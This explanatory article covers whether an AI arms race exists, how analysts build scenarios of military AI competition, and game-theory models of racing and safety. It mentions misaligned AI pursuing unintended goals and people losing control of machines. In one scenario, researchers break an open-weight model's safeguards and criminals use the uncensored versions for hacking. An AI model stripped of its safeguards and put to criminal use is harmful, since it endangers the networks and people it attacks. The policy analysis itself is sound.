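# Scenarios for an AI arms race: cooperation, proliferation and war between AI systems

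## What an AI arms race is, and the futures it might lead to

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons quickly, each in response to the other. Britain and Germany had one in battleships from 1897 to 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union had a longer one in nuclear weapons. Since the mid-2010s, officials, researchers and journalists have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence, usually with the United States and China in mind. Some use it for competition over drones that choose their own targets, and others for a contest to build a machine smarter than any person. Some specialists think that no AI arms race exists.

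The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter definition in 1979, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre uses in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Two states are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their military rivalry, not domestic pressures. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely entangled foreign and defence policies. By Wallace's figures, military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, sometimes by 20 or 25.

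An arms race differs from ordinary modernisation in its growth rate. An army that buys better radios is modernising, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. An arms race also differs from commercial rivalry. Private firms make most of the investment in AI, and most of that money has nothing to do with weapons. But commercial and military AI overlap. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), now look to commercial firms for AI because the big state arms makers have struggled with it, according to Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*.

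### What states compete over

Military uses of AI fall roughly into four groups, and a state can lead in one while it trails in another.

Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Arbel and Tokson (2026) report in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that Russia and Ukraine already fly drones that can find and destroy a target without explicit human permission.

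Decision aids are programs that merge reports from satellites, radars and other sources, pick out possible targets and suggest options to a commander, but don't fire weapons themselves. The American Maven Smart System is one, and Israel and Ukraine have their own. Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA has a special reason to want them: it regards its own officers as a weak point and hopes that software will make up for their shortcomings.

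In cyber operations, states break into computer networks or defend them. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects AI to spread fastest and most dangerously in this area, because software is not limited by fuel, roads or factories.

The last group is the most capable general models, which companies train to do almost any mental task. The goal people have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, and then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US try to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Some people think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one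 state impose its will on all the others, whereas a better drone gives an edge only until the enemy copies it. Arguments about whether there is "an AI arms race" therefore often combine two questions, one about military equipment and one about superintelligence, and the evidence on them differs a good deal.

### Why arming can make both sides less safe

In 1978 Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to feel safe makes its rival feel less safe. Scharre's historical example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany took an interest in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on gas. Both armies ended up with gas, which increased the suffering and gave neither side much advantage.

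The AI version concerns speed. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asked what America should do if a rival handed its decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if they decided badly. A commander who keeps people in charge of each decision is then slower, and feels pressure to automate. The trouble starts when the rival sees this and automates further. Both sides may end up with forces that act too fast for the people who are supposed to direct them. Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, though, as the political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out, since it may deter an attack.

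How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The balance favoured defence on the Western Front in 1915, where trenches and machine guns let small garrisons stop much larger attacks. When attack is easier, a state that waits may lose the war in its first days, so any arms purchase by a neighbour looks alarming. It is unclear which side AI will favour. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who fear that it will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent new biological weapons, and others who want to steer research towards tools that help defenders.

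Strategic stability is a condition in which no side gains by striking first or by building up quickly. Missile submarines are the standard example. As long as they stay hidden, a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still retaliate, so attacking it makes no sense. If AI let one side find the other's submarines, retaliation would be less certain. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this will happen, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent searcher. Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Chinese military tenders could feed that fear, since those that Probasco and colleagues examined included numerous requests for technology to detect US vessels on and under the sea.

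### Does the label fit?

Scharre argues against the phrase "AI arms race" for two reasons. First, AI is a general technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and can't be counted the way missiles can. Second, military spending on it was far too low to count as an arms race. One estimate put US military research on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In the later interview with Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use the technology best.

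The point that AI is a general technology like electricity, not a weapon, is more about the term "arms race" than about the competition itself. States can still race to build weapons that use AI, such as drones that pick their own targets. Scharre himself thinks the competition is dangerous whatever it is called.

The point about money is now dated. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests such systems with their makers, received $225.9 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion. The trade publication MeriTalk reports a further $58.5 billion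 for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". That $58.5 billion is 4 per cent of the $1,450 billion total in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Without the arsenal, the share is under 1 per cent, which is about the same as Scharre's figure.

Only $1 billion of the money requested for the autonomous warfare group was in the ordinary budget, however (Breaking Defense, 2026). The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion that way in October, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that the $350 billion reconciliation package was "not going to happen"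 (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The draft bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, of which $3 billion is additional money for the autonomous warfare group. That $3 billion is a small fraction of the request but about thirteen times what the group received in 2026.

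Wallace's test uses total military budgets, and its result here depends on the same uncertainty. The U.S. Government's budget document puts the 2027 defence request 44 per cent, or $441 billion, above the 2026 level, which would count as an arms race by any numerical threshold. Without the $350 billion in doubt, the rise is about 9 per cent before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. Much of the increase would in any case buy missiles, ships and missile defence.

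China's total military spending rose from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, in constant prices, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. That is growth of a little over 7 per cent a year, which is faster than normal but slower than in an arms race. How much of the money goes on AI is hard to say. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used public contracts from 2020 to estimate that it was at least $1.6 billion a year. Even the American figures from that time vary widely. Scharre cites $5 billion, while the South China Morning Post reported estimates of $0.8 to $1.3 billion for AI, with autonomous systems counted separately. Judged by spending, the "arms race" label fits the American side better than it did in 2021, but nobody outside China can confirm that Chinese military AI spending has jumped at the same time.

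But spending is an indirect test of an arms race, in which each side builds because the other does. There is better evidence of that reaction. The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones as a counter to China (Defense One, 2026). Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Those that dealt with command, sensing and targeting clearly emphasised offsetting American strengths, above all warships and satellites. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. The PLA seems to be experimenting widely with the United States in mind, though the study could not cover classified contracts, which might look different.

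Each side is only partly reacting to the other. The PLA also wants decision aids because it doubts its own officers. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney cited the fighting in Ukraine when he defended the 2027 drone request to reporters. Wallace's definition of an arms race excludes growth caused by domestic pressures, and there have been plenty of those. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI invoked China while pushing for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

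### The supposed race to superintelligence

The case for calling it an arms race is weaker for the most capable general models. Rendall and colleagues find it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China, at least in public, neither talks nor behaves as if it were trying to get there first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe the story, but Rendall and colleagues suspect that others may be exaggerating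 the threat because they gain from it.

This evidence is limited to what China says and does publicly, and a government that had decided to race might well keep quiet about it. Even so, people who assert a two-sided race to superintelligence have not yet shown that China is racing.

Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that "race" is the wrong description of AI competition, because there is no finish line and the leader's knowledge leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version, R1. Arbel and Tokson concede that stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines are counterexamples, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and craft knowledge. Their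 argument would also be weaker if AI systems began to improve themselves so fast that rivals could never catch up with the leader. They think shortages of hardware and electricity would prevent this, but most hopes of a decisive advantage assume it will happen.

Talk of a race could create one through the security dilemma, with words and budgets in place of weapons. American leaders declare a race, as Hegseth did when he said that "speed wins", and spend accordingly. Beijing takes the spending as a sign of hostile intent and speeds up. Washington then points to the Chinese effort as proof that it was right. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now. The reasoning is sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. The PLA tenders, for example, predate the White House's 2025 plan *Winning the Race*, so they cannot be a response to it.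 American fleets and satellites would also have worried Chinese planners without any talk of a race.

### Do arms races cause wars?

Scholars disagree about whether arms races lead to war. Wallace's 1979 study covered 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had inflated the count by splitting the world wars into many separate pairs of countries. When Paul Diehl recounted in 1983 with different rules, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and most of the wars had no such build-up before them. Recounting also can't show whether arms races cause wars, because states that expect to fight each other arm first, so hostility may produce both the race and the war.

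Glaser argues that many past arms races wasted money, soured relations and made war more likely, but that arming can be sensible when attack has the advantage, when a declining state faces a rising one, or when new technology makes the leader's existing weapons obsolete. Governments could believe that any of these conditions applies to AI, which is one reason why telling them that racing is foolish may not persuade them.

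### Three futures

Analysts often use scenarios to study where the competition could lead. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, used to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. Which scenario comes about depends on factors called drivers, such as how fast the technology spreads and whether rivals can check on each other.

In a cooperative future, the rivals still distrust each other but accept limits. They might keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, warn each other of accidents, or share research on keeping advanced systems under control.

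Proliferation means the spread of a military capability to more states or to armed groups. In this future, no great power keeps its lead for long, and smaller armies, militias and criminal gangs get tools that only the richest states once had. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that small wars speed up proliferation because they show everyone which systems work.

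The third future is war with AI systems on both sides. It could begin with a deliberate attack, or with a clash between machines that escalates before anyone in either government understands it.

Unrestrained racing is a process that can lead to any of these three futures. Rivals who are frightened or exhausted by the race may reach an agreement, as the naval powers did in the Washington treaty of 1922, which halted their battleship race for a time. If rivals build fast, sell to allies and guard their secrets badly, they spread the technology. They may fight if each fears that the other is about to pull ahead.

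## How analysts build scenarios of military AI competition

Analysts start with a specific decision, because a question like "What will AI do to war?" is too broad. A government might ask whether to spend the next five years restricting a rival's access to AI chips or negotiating limits with it. The right answer depends on unknowns, such as whether the rival could catch up anyway. Analysts list these unknowns, pick the few that matter most, work out how they could combine, and check how each policy would do in each combination.

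### From a question to a set of worlds

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gives an unusually detailed account of scenario building. The researchers began by listing 25 drivers, from a public backlash against AI to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Each had to be able to change a large decision, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty.

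They then cut the list to nine by removing drivers that work mainly through other drivers. A public backlash would matter mostly by making a treaty more likely, and a treaty was already on the list. They also removed mass unemployment because it is largely a consequence of how capable AI becomes. The cut was necessary because each added driver multiplies the number of combinations. If each driver is a yes-or-no question, nine drivers give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and 25 would give more than 33 million.

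The questions also have to be precise enough for two people to agree on the answers. In this study, rivalry between the United States and China counts as "escalating" only when both governments have launched big projects (for instance, with more than $10 billion of investment) to gain a decisive advantage through AI. The answer to the question about powerful open-weight models is "yes" once anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations.

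Next, analysts throw out combinations that make no sense, usually by looking for pairs of answers that can't go together. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the grid, or 128 of its 512 combinations. Özcan and colleagues ruled out an arms race in a world where AI does not speed up AI research at least threefold, reasoning that without that speedup governments would not treat AI as a national security priority. This is questionable, since the American drone budget and the PLA's tenders show governments competing over military AI for much more ordinary reasons. The rule fits their definition, which covers only a race for decisive advantage, but it largely leaves out competition over drones and targeting software.

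They dropped another set of combinations for convenience. Worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse seemed plausible to them, but less useful for planning. (The pair of answers printed beside this explanation is the wrong one. It would have removed the worlds with misuse, which they meant to keep.)

The remaining steps are less mechanical. The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten storylines, wrote them up year by year, and sent the drafts to 20 outside experts. In the first draft of the arms race scenario, state-backed competition led to acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, hostile stand-off was just as plausible, so the published scenario has both endings. The nine drivers did not determine whether the race ended in war, so the writers had to decide.

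While writing the scenarios, analysts note signposts, observable events that make one scenario more likely than the others. Assumption-based planning, a technique developed by the American research institute RAND, is a systematic way to do this. The planner lists every assumption a plan depends on, then looks for events that would show an assumption starting to fail. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) draws on this technique for its eight futures and, after each story, lists the assumptions it depends on. Finally, planners ask how each policy under discussion would turn out in every scenario.

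### An illustration with four drivers

As an illustration, suppose a government wants to know how its rivalry with another AI power could develop, and picks four yes-or-no questions as drivers. No study has used exactly these drivers.

- **Does a lead last?** *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on the economics of AI competition, points out that being ahead is not enough. What matters is whether the gap shrinks or grows over time. A RAND model compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In some runs the gap grows because the best AI speeds up further AI research, and in others because widespread use earns money for more investment.
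- **Can the rivals see each other's programmes?** If they can, each knows roughly how far ahead or behind it is, and can check whether the other is keeping a promise.
- **Does capability spread easily?** Here "yes" means that many states and armed groups soon get something close to the best systems, through theft, copying or open-weight release.
- **Do machines have authority to act?** "Yes" means that AI systems may use force without asking a person first.

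Four questions with two answers each give sixteen combinations. Four of these are inconsistent, because a lead can't last if everyone soon gets the same capability. The other twelve fall into six worlds.

| World | Lead lasts? | Programmes visible? | Spreads easily? | Machines may act? | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing window | Yes | Yes | No | Either | 2 |
| Hidden lead | Yes | No | No | Either | 2 |
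| Checked rivalry | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Blind rivalry | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Hair trigger | No | Either | No | Yes | 2 |
| Open field | No | Either | Yes | Either | 4 |

In the closing window, the weaker side sees that it is falling behind permanently and may attack while it still can. In the hidden lead, the weaker side may not discover that it is behind until it is too late. Checked rivalry is the best setting for cooperation because the two sides are evenly matched, can verify each other's conduct, and have people making the decisions. Blind rivalry resembles the tenser years of the Cold War, when each side had to guess what the other was building. In the hair-trigger world, machines could start the fighting themselves. The open field is the scenario in which military AI proliferates.

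A change in one answer can move the rivals from one world to another. If two evenly matched powers in a checked rivalry let their drones fire without approval, they enter the hair-trigger world. If they expel each other's inspectors instead, they enter a blind rivalry. If a follower finds a way to catch up and people still control the weapons, a closing window becomes a checked rivalry. Pavel and colleagues similarly think that widespread proliferation would probably prevent their own war scenario but would bring other dangers.

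Some of these changes are hard to undo. A government can withdraw a machine's authority to fire, at least formally, but nobody can recall a model once its parameters are on the internet. If someone stole and published a leading model, that would also change two answers at once, ending the lead and spreading the capability, so the rivals could go straight from a closing window to the open field.

Governments also change which scenario they are in through their own actions. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Sullivan and Feldman built a similar grid of eight worlds from three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. In one of these worlds, the United States alone is trying to reach superintelligence. They expect that if it succeeded, China would probably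 start racing overnight, which would end the conditions the American policy was designed for.

### Testing policies and watching for signposts

The six worlds are useful because they show where a sensible-sounding policy would backfire. Mutual inspection helps in a checked rivalry, where it lets each side confirm that the other is respecting a limit. In a closing window, the same inspections would show the weaker side how far behind it was, which might hasten an attack. An advocate of transparency therefore needs a view on whether leads last, which is more a question of technology and economics than of diplomacy.

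Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might have to consider a crash programme like the Manhattan Project if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing for it. They argue that if it is easy to copy, concentrating the work in a single national champion would add little security, because others would soon copy whatever it built. In that case they would put more effort into protecting computer networks, infrastructure and public health from attack. Such defences would be useful in all six worlds of the illustration, but most of all in the open field.

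Few policies work well in every scenario, so planners also need signposts that show when to switch policies. One signpost for whether leads last is how long followers take to match a new model. The four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 suggested that leads don't last. For the spread of AI, a signpost is the capability of the best model that anyone can download. For machine authority, a signpost would be a change in a military's rules on who must approve a strike, if the military published those rules.

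Visibility is harder to judge from outside. In The Corked Bottle, one of RAND's eight futures, the United States and China sign a treaty restricting AGI, but both secretly keep developing it. Because inspections are patchy, each watches the other for sudden scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth, signs that might appear only after the cheating had succeeded. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise warns that AGI might not arrive at one clear, observable moment. It recommends that the US government track the inputs to AGI and set performance thresholds for the most advanced systems, so that officials can monitor progress before AGI arrives.

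### Proliferation and war at the same time

In the grid, cooperation, proliferation and war between AI systems can overlap. Machines have authority to act in six of the twelve remaining combinations, and two of those six are in the open field. In those two, many states and armed groups have advanced systems, and some of the systems can start shooting on their own.

*AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who work on AI policy in Canada, describes a world of this kind, called "Precarious Precipice". By 2030 most states and even large companies have their own advanced models, though nobody has reached AGI. Rogue states can use theirs for cyberattacks and possibly biological weapons. A sudden advance might also let one great power find another's mobile nuclear missiles, which would weaken deterrence and make a major war more likely. The great powers in this scenario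 therefore face threats from the spread of AI as well as from each other.

The "Decentralised mayhem" storyline in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also combines proliferation with cooperation. A fictional American company releases the weights of a powerful model with safeguards against misuse. In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks the safeguards, and criminals use the uncensored versions for automated hacking. Governments often ignore attacks on their rivals. Then hackers compromise thousands of American servers, and the authorities cause billions of dollars in damage by shutting them down. The United States, the European Union and China eventually pass matching laws against publishing the largest models. The story does not end in war, but proliferation first worsens relations between the powers and then gives them a reason to cooperate.

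### How the main studies differ

RAND's grid, developed by Pavel and colleagues, sets out eight futures. It combines two ways AGI might be developed, by several actors in a close race or by one clear leader, with four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain it, both lose it, or development stops. The team tested some early versions of the scenarios in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, then revised them. In "Cold War 2", evenly matched American and Chinese forces full of autonomous systems risk war by miscalculation. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it is falling permanently behind and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, much as Japan did at Pearl Harbor.

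The grid's second dimension is a result rather than a driver. The grid pairs each degree of centralisation with all four results, so it can't show that centralisation makes any of them more likely. Pavel and colleagues still conclude that the degree of centralisation is perhaps the most important factor in how AGI develops. The support for that conclusion comes from their interviews, mostly with AI specialists. They acknowledge that this mix of interviewees may have tilted the scenarios towards technical factors.

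Cass-Beggs and da Mota separated causes from results in their scenarios. Their report came out of a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) ran with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers used five speeds of AI progress, two degrees of human control and three numbers of leading developers, giving 30 combinations. They chose five scenarios, favouring extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. Two of the five have superintelligence under reliable human control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this highly unlikely, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

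Of Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenarios, "Hypercompetition", in which two or more actors each control a superintelligence, carries the greatest danger of war. They think the rivalry could settle into a stable balance, especially if the superintelligences gave their owners accurate advice about the benefits of peace. The most dangerous period would come earlier, while the rivals were still racing and unsure of each other's strength.

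*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development and, instead of using the grid, works out what each state would do. Once AI does most AI research, the side with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing. The race can then end in three ways: one superpower dominates all the others, people lose control of the machines, or a superpower that is about to lose attacks first. The attack is likely if progress is predictable or if the leader fails to hide its programme, because the trailing superpower then knows it is running out of time.

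In the illustration's terms, this model covers only the closing window and the hidden lead. It assumes there is no cooperation, and proliferation plays little part because the leader keeps pulling away. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also reasons step by step from the logic of a race, but it reaches a different list of outcomes, mainly because it allows for an agreement and a tie. It describes four outcomes as the only possible ones: the race stops by agreement or outside force, one party wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time.

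According to the branching model, fast AI progress should be easier to forecast than most things, because access to the best AI would overwhelmingly determine who prevails. CNAS disputes that technology leads so directly to power, since a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, and might not always succeed. If CNAS is right, a state that is behind has less reason to panic, and the forecast of an early attack is much less convincing. The branching model is also far less definite about what happens if AI progress levels off before machines can do most AI research. For that case, it includes a list of dangers, such as new weapons that could undermine nuclear deterrence, but no prediction of which will happen.

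The RAND, CIGI and Centre for Future Generations studies all make the number of leading developers a main driver. Their agreement is not fully independent, because the same people were involved in several of the projects. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support, were among the 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. None of these studies, nor the branching model, uses machines' authority to fire as a main driver. They focus mostly on who would build the most powerful general AI, so they are less useful for understanding how two armies of drones might start a war.

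### Why detailed stories mislead

Every scenario is a chain of events, and the whole chain can be unlikely even when each event is likely. Suppose a scenario has five steps: one country gains a lasting lead in AI, its rival finds out, the rival decides that it can't catch up, the rival attacks the leader's data centres, and the leader responds with autonomous weapons. If each step is 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. With ten such steps, it would be under 3 per cent.

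The steps in a real crisis are not independent. A government that has decided it can't catch up is more likely to attack than one that hasn't. If the 70 per cent for each step already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, 17 per cent is still correct. If it is the chance of each step on its own, and the steps tend to occur together, the true figure could be much higher, though never above 70 per cent.

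People tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, though theirs should have been no higher, because every future with both events also includes the break in relations. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine. A year-by-year AI scenario with named companies and dated crises has the same effect on its readers.

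An outcome can be likely even if each story that leads to it is unlikely. If four independent routes could lead to a war between AI powers, each with a 17 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 52 per cent. Refuting one story about how such a war begins therefore does not rule out the others.

Scenario builders reply that they are not forecasting. Özcan and colleagues decided against giving their scenarios probabilities because they wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. Pavel and colleagues chose futures with large effects over likely ones. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned of a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". On this view, a scenario is like a fire drill, which is useful for checking that the doors open even though fires are rare.

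The reply works well for cheap precautions, such as a hotline between capitals, which are worth having even if the danger is remote. It works less well when preparing for one future makes another worse. A crash programme might protect a country if its rival is already racing but start a race if the rival isn't, so the decision depends on which is more likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves rely on probability when they argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would justify preparing for it. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose a base case and then test their policies against worse ones, according to a summary by Observatorio Global. Choosing a base case means judging which future is most likely. That can't be judged from the scenarios or by counting how many end badly, because their writers often picked the darker futures on purpose.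 Past forecasts and exercises with human players give some evidence.

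## Why rivals race even when racing is dangerous

Several of these scenarios begin with two governments racing, although both would be safer if neither did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this can happen even when both governments act sensibly and neither is aggressive. It also shows when they could stop racing.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

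Suppose two states must each decide whether to race for advanced AI or hold back, and neither learns the other's choice in time to react. Each would most like to race alone and win (a payoff of 4), followed by mutual restraint (3), a race between the two (2), and holding back while the rival races (1). In the table, the state's own payoff comes first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
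|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too, and if its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promises don't help, because a state that believes its rival's promise gains by breaking its own. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it the Prisoner's Dilemma.

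Whether rivals are in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. A government that would rather see nobody race than win alone isn't in one, because it has no reason to race if it trusts its rival not to.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from this game, with the United States and China as players, and adds complications one at a time. In the first version, economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising arms that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, and the competition gets worse. In the table above, such a weapon might raise the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 10 and cut the payoff for being left behind from 1 to −5. Racing was already the better choice, but a country that cooperates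 while its rival races would now end up much worse off.

Root finds that repeating the game makes this race more competitive, although repetition should help by letting states punish cheating later. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that AGI arrives only once and then the game is over, which may be part of the reason. The threat of punishment next year does little to deter a state that expects to have won by then. Root then adds pre-emptive strikes, which increase the instability further. A state that holds back now has to worry about being attacked as well as falling behind, and so does its rival.

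Only the last addition could favour cooperation. Root lets shared dangers build up as the race goes on, including misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). Even a 5 per cent chance each year of a disaster that ruins both sides adds up to about 40 per cent over ten years. Root concludes that such risks could create the conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

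Suppose that any racing, by one state or both, lowers each state's payoff in the table by 1.5. Racing alone now yields 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. But if the rival races, racing yields 0.5 and holding back yields −0.5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

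Abraham and colleagues work out exactly where a Prisoner's Dilemma turns into this friendlier game. In their model, the first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either of them accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A cautious country has a probability x of beating one that accelerates, where x is less than one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance, so accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

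(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating is worth 2. Both countries will accelerate if the expected damage is below 2, but mutual caution becomes stable if it is higher. The incentive to accelerate depends on the gap between winning and losing, not the size of the prize. If the loser could copy the winner's AI within months, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's reasoning model, B would be close to A and even a modest danger would justify caution.

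In the model, the full expected damage c applies as soon as one country accelerates, so a country whose rival is already racing can't make the world any safer by holding back. This assumption may make racing look better than it is, because a second reckless programme would probably add to the danger. If it added more than 2 to the expected damage in this example, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

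### Trading safety for speed

These games treat racing as a yes-or-no choice, but in practice developers also decide how much testing to skip. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman introduced this decision in a 2016 model, *Racing to the Precipice*. According to Abraham and colleagues, it examines how the teams' abilities, information and hostility to each other affect the precautions they take, and therefore the chance of disaster. It does not explain why the teams invest in the race.

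*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a later version of the model to show how much risk racers may tolerate. Careful developers spend resources on safety and move at speed 1. Careless ones skip this and move at a higher speed, s, but risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. When the prize is close, safety is better for the group if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but carelessness still spreads if the risk is below 1 − 1/(3s). If careless developers are one and a half times as fast, carelessness therefore spreads against the group's interest when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent.

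The problem can reverse when the prize is far away and developers live off their intermediate products, because at low risks they may then be more careful than is good for the group. Believing that the prize is near is therefore dangerous even if the belief is false. Cimpeanu and colleagues also find less carelessness when some developers have many more connections than others, but that is little reassurance in a contest between two superpowers.

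### The suicide region

In that model, a careful developer loses nothing when a careless rival has a disaster. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes instead that nobody escapes. Two states compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader, with payoff L, and the other is the follower, with payoff F:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

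- **V** is the economic value of AGI.
- **π** is the probability that the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. It rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed at which that research makes AGI safer.
- **S** is the follower's share of the market, between 0 and 1. Tan expects it to be close to 0.
- **D** is the cost to each state, in money, of the worldwide catastrophe that follows if the AGI is misaligned.
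- **I** is the leader's investment, which it can't get back.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it does not affect whether a state does better by leading or following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π). The expected loss does affect whether leading yields a net gain, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

If S = 0.2, π = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 10, the payoffs are L = 0.64V − 3 and F = 0.16V − 2. Leading is better than following once V exceeds about 2.1, but its expected payoff is positive only above about 4.7. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At V = 3, for instance, the leader can expect to lose 1.08 and the follower 1.52, so a state that is sure its rival will deploy would rather deploy first, even at an expected loss.

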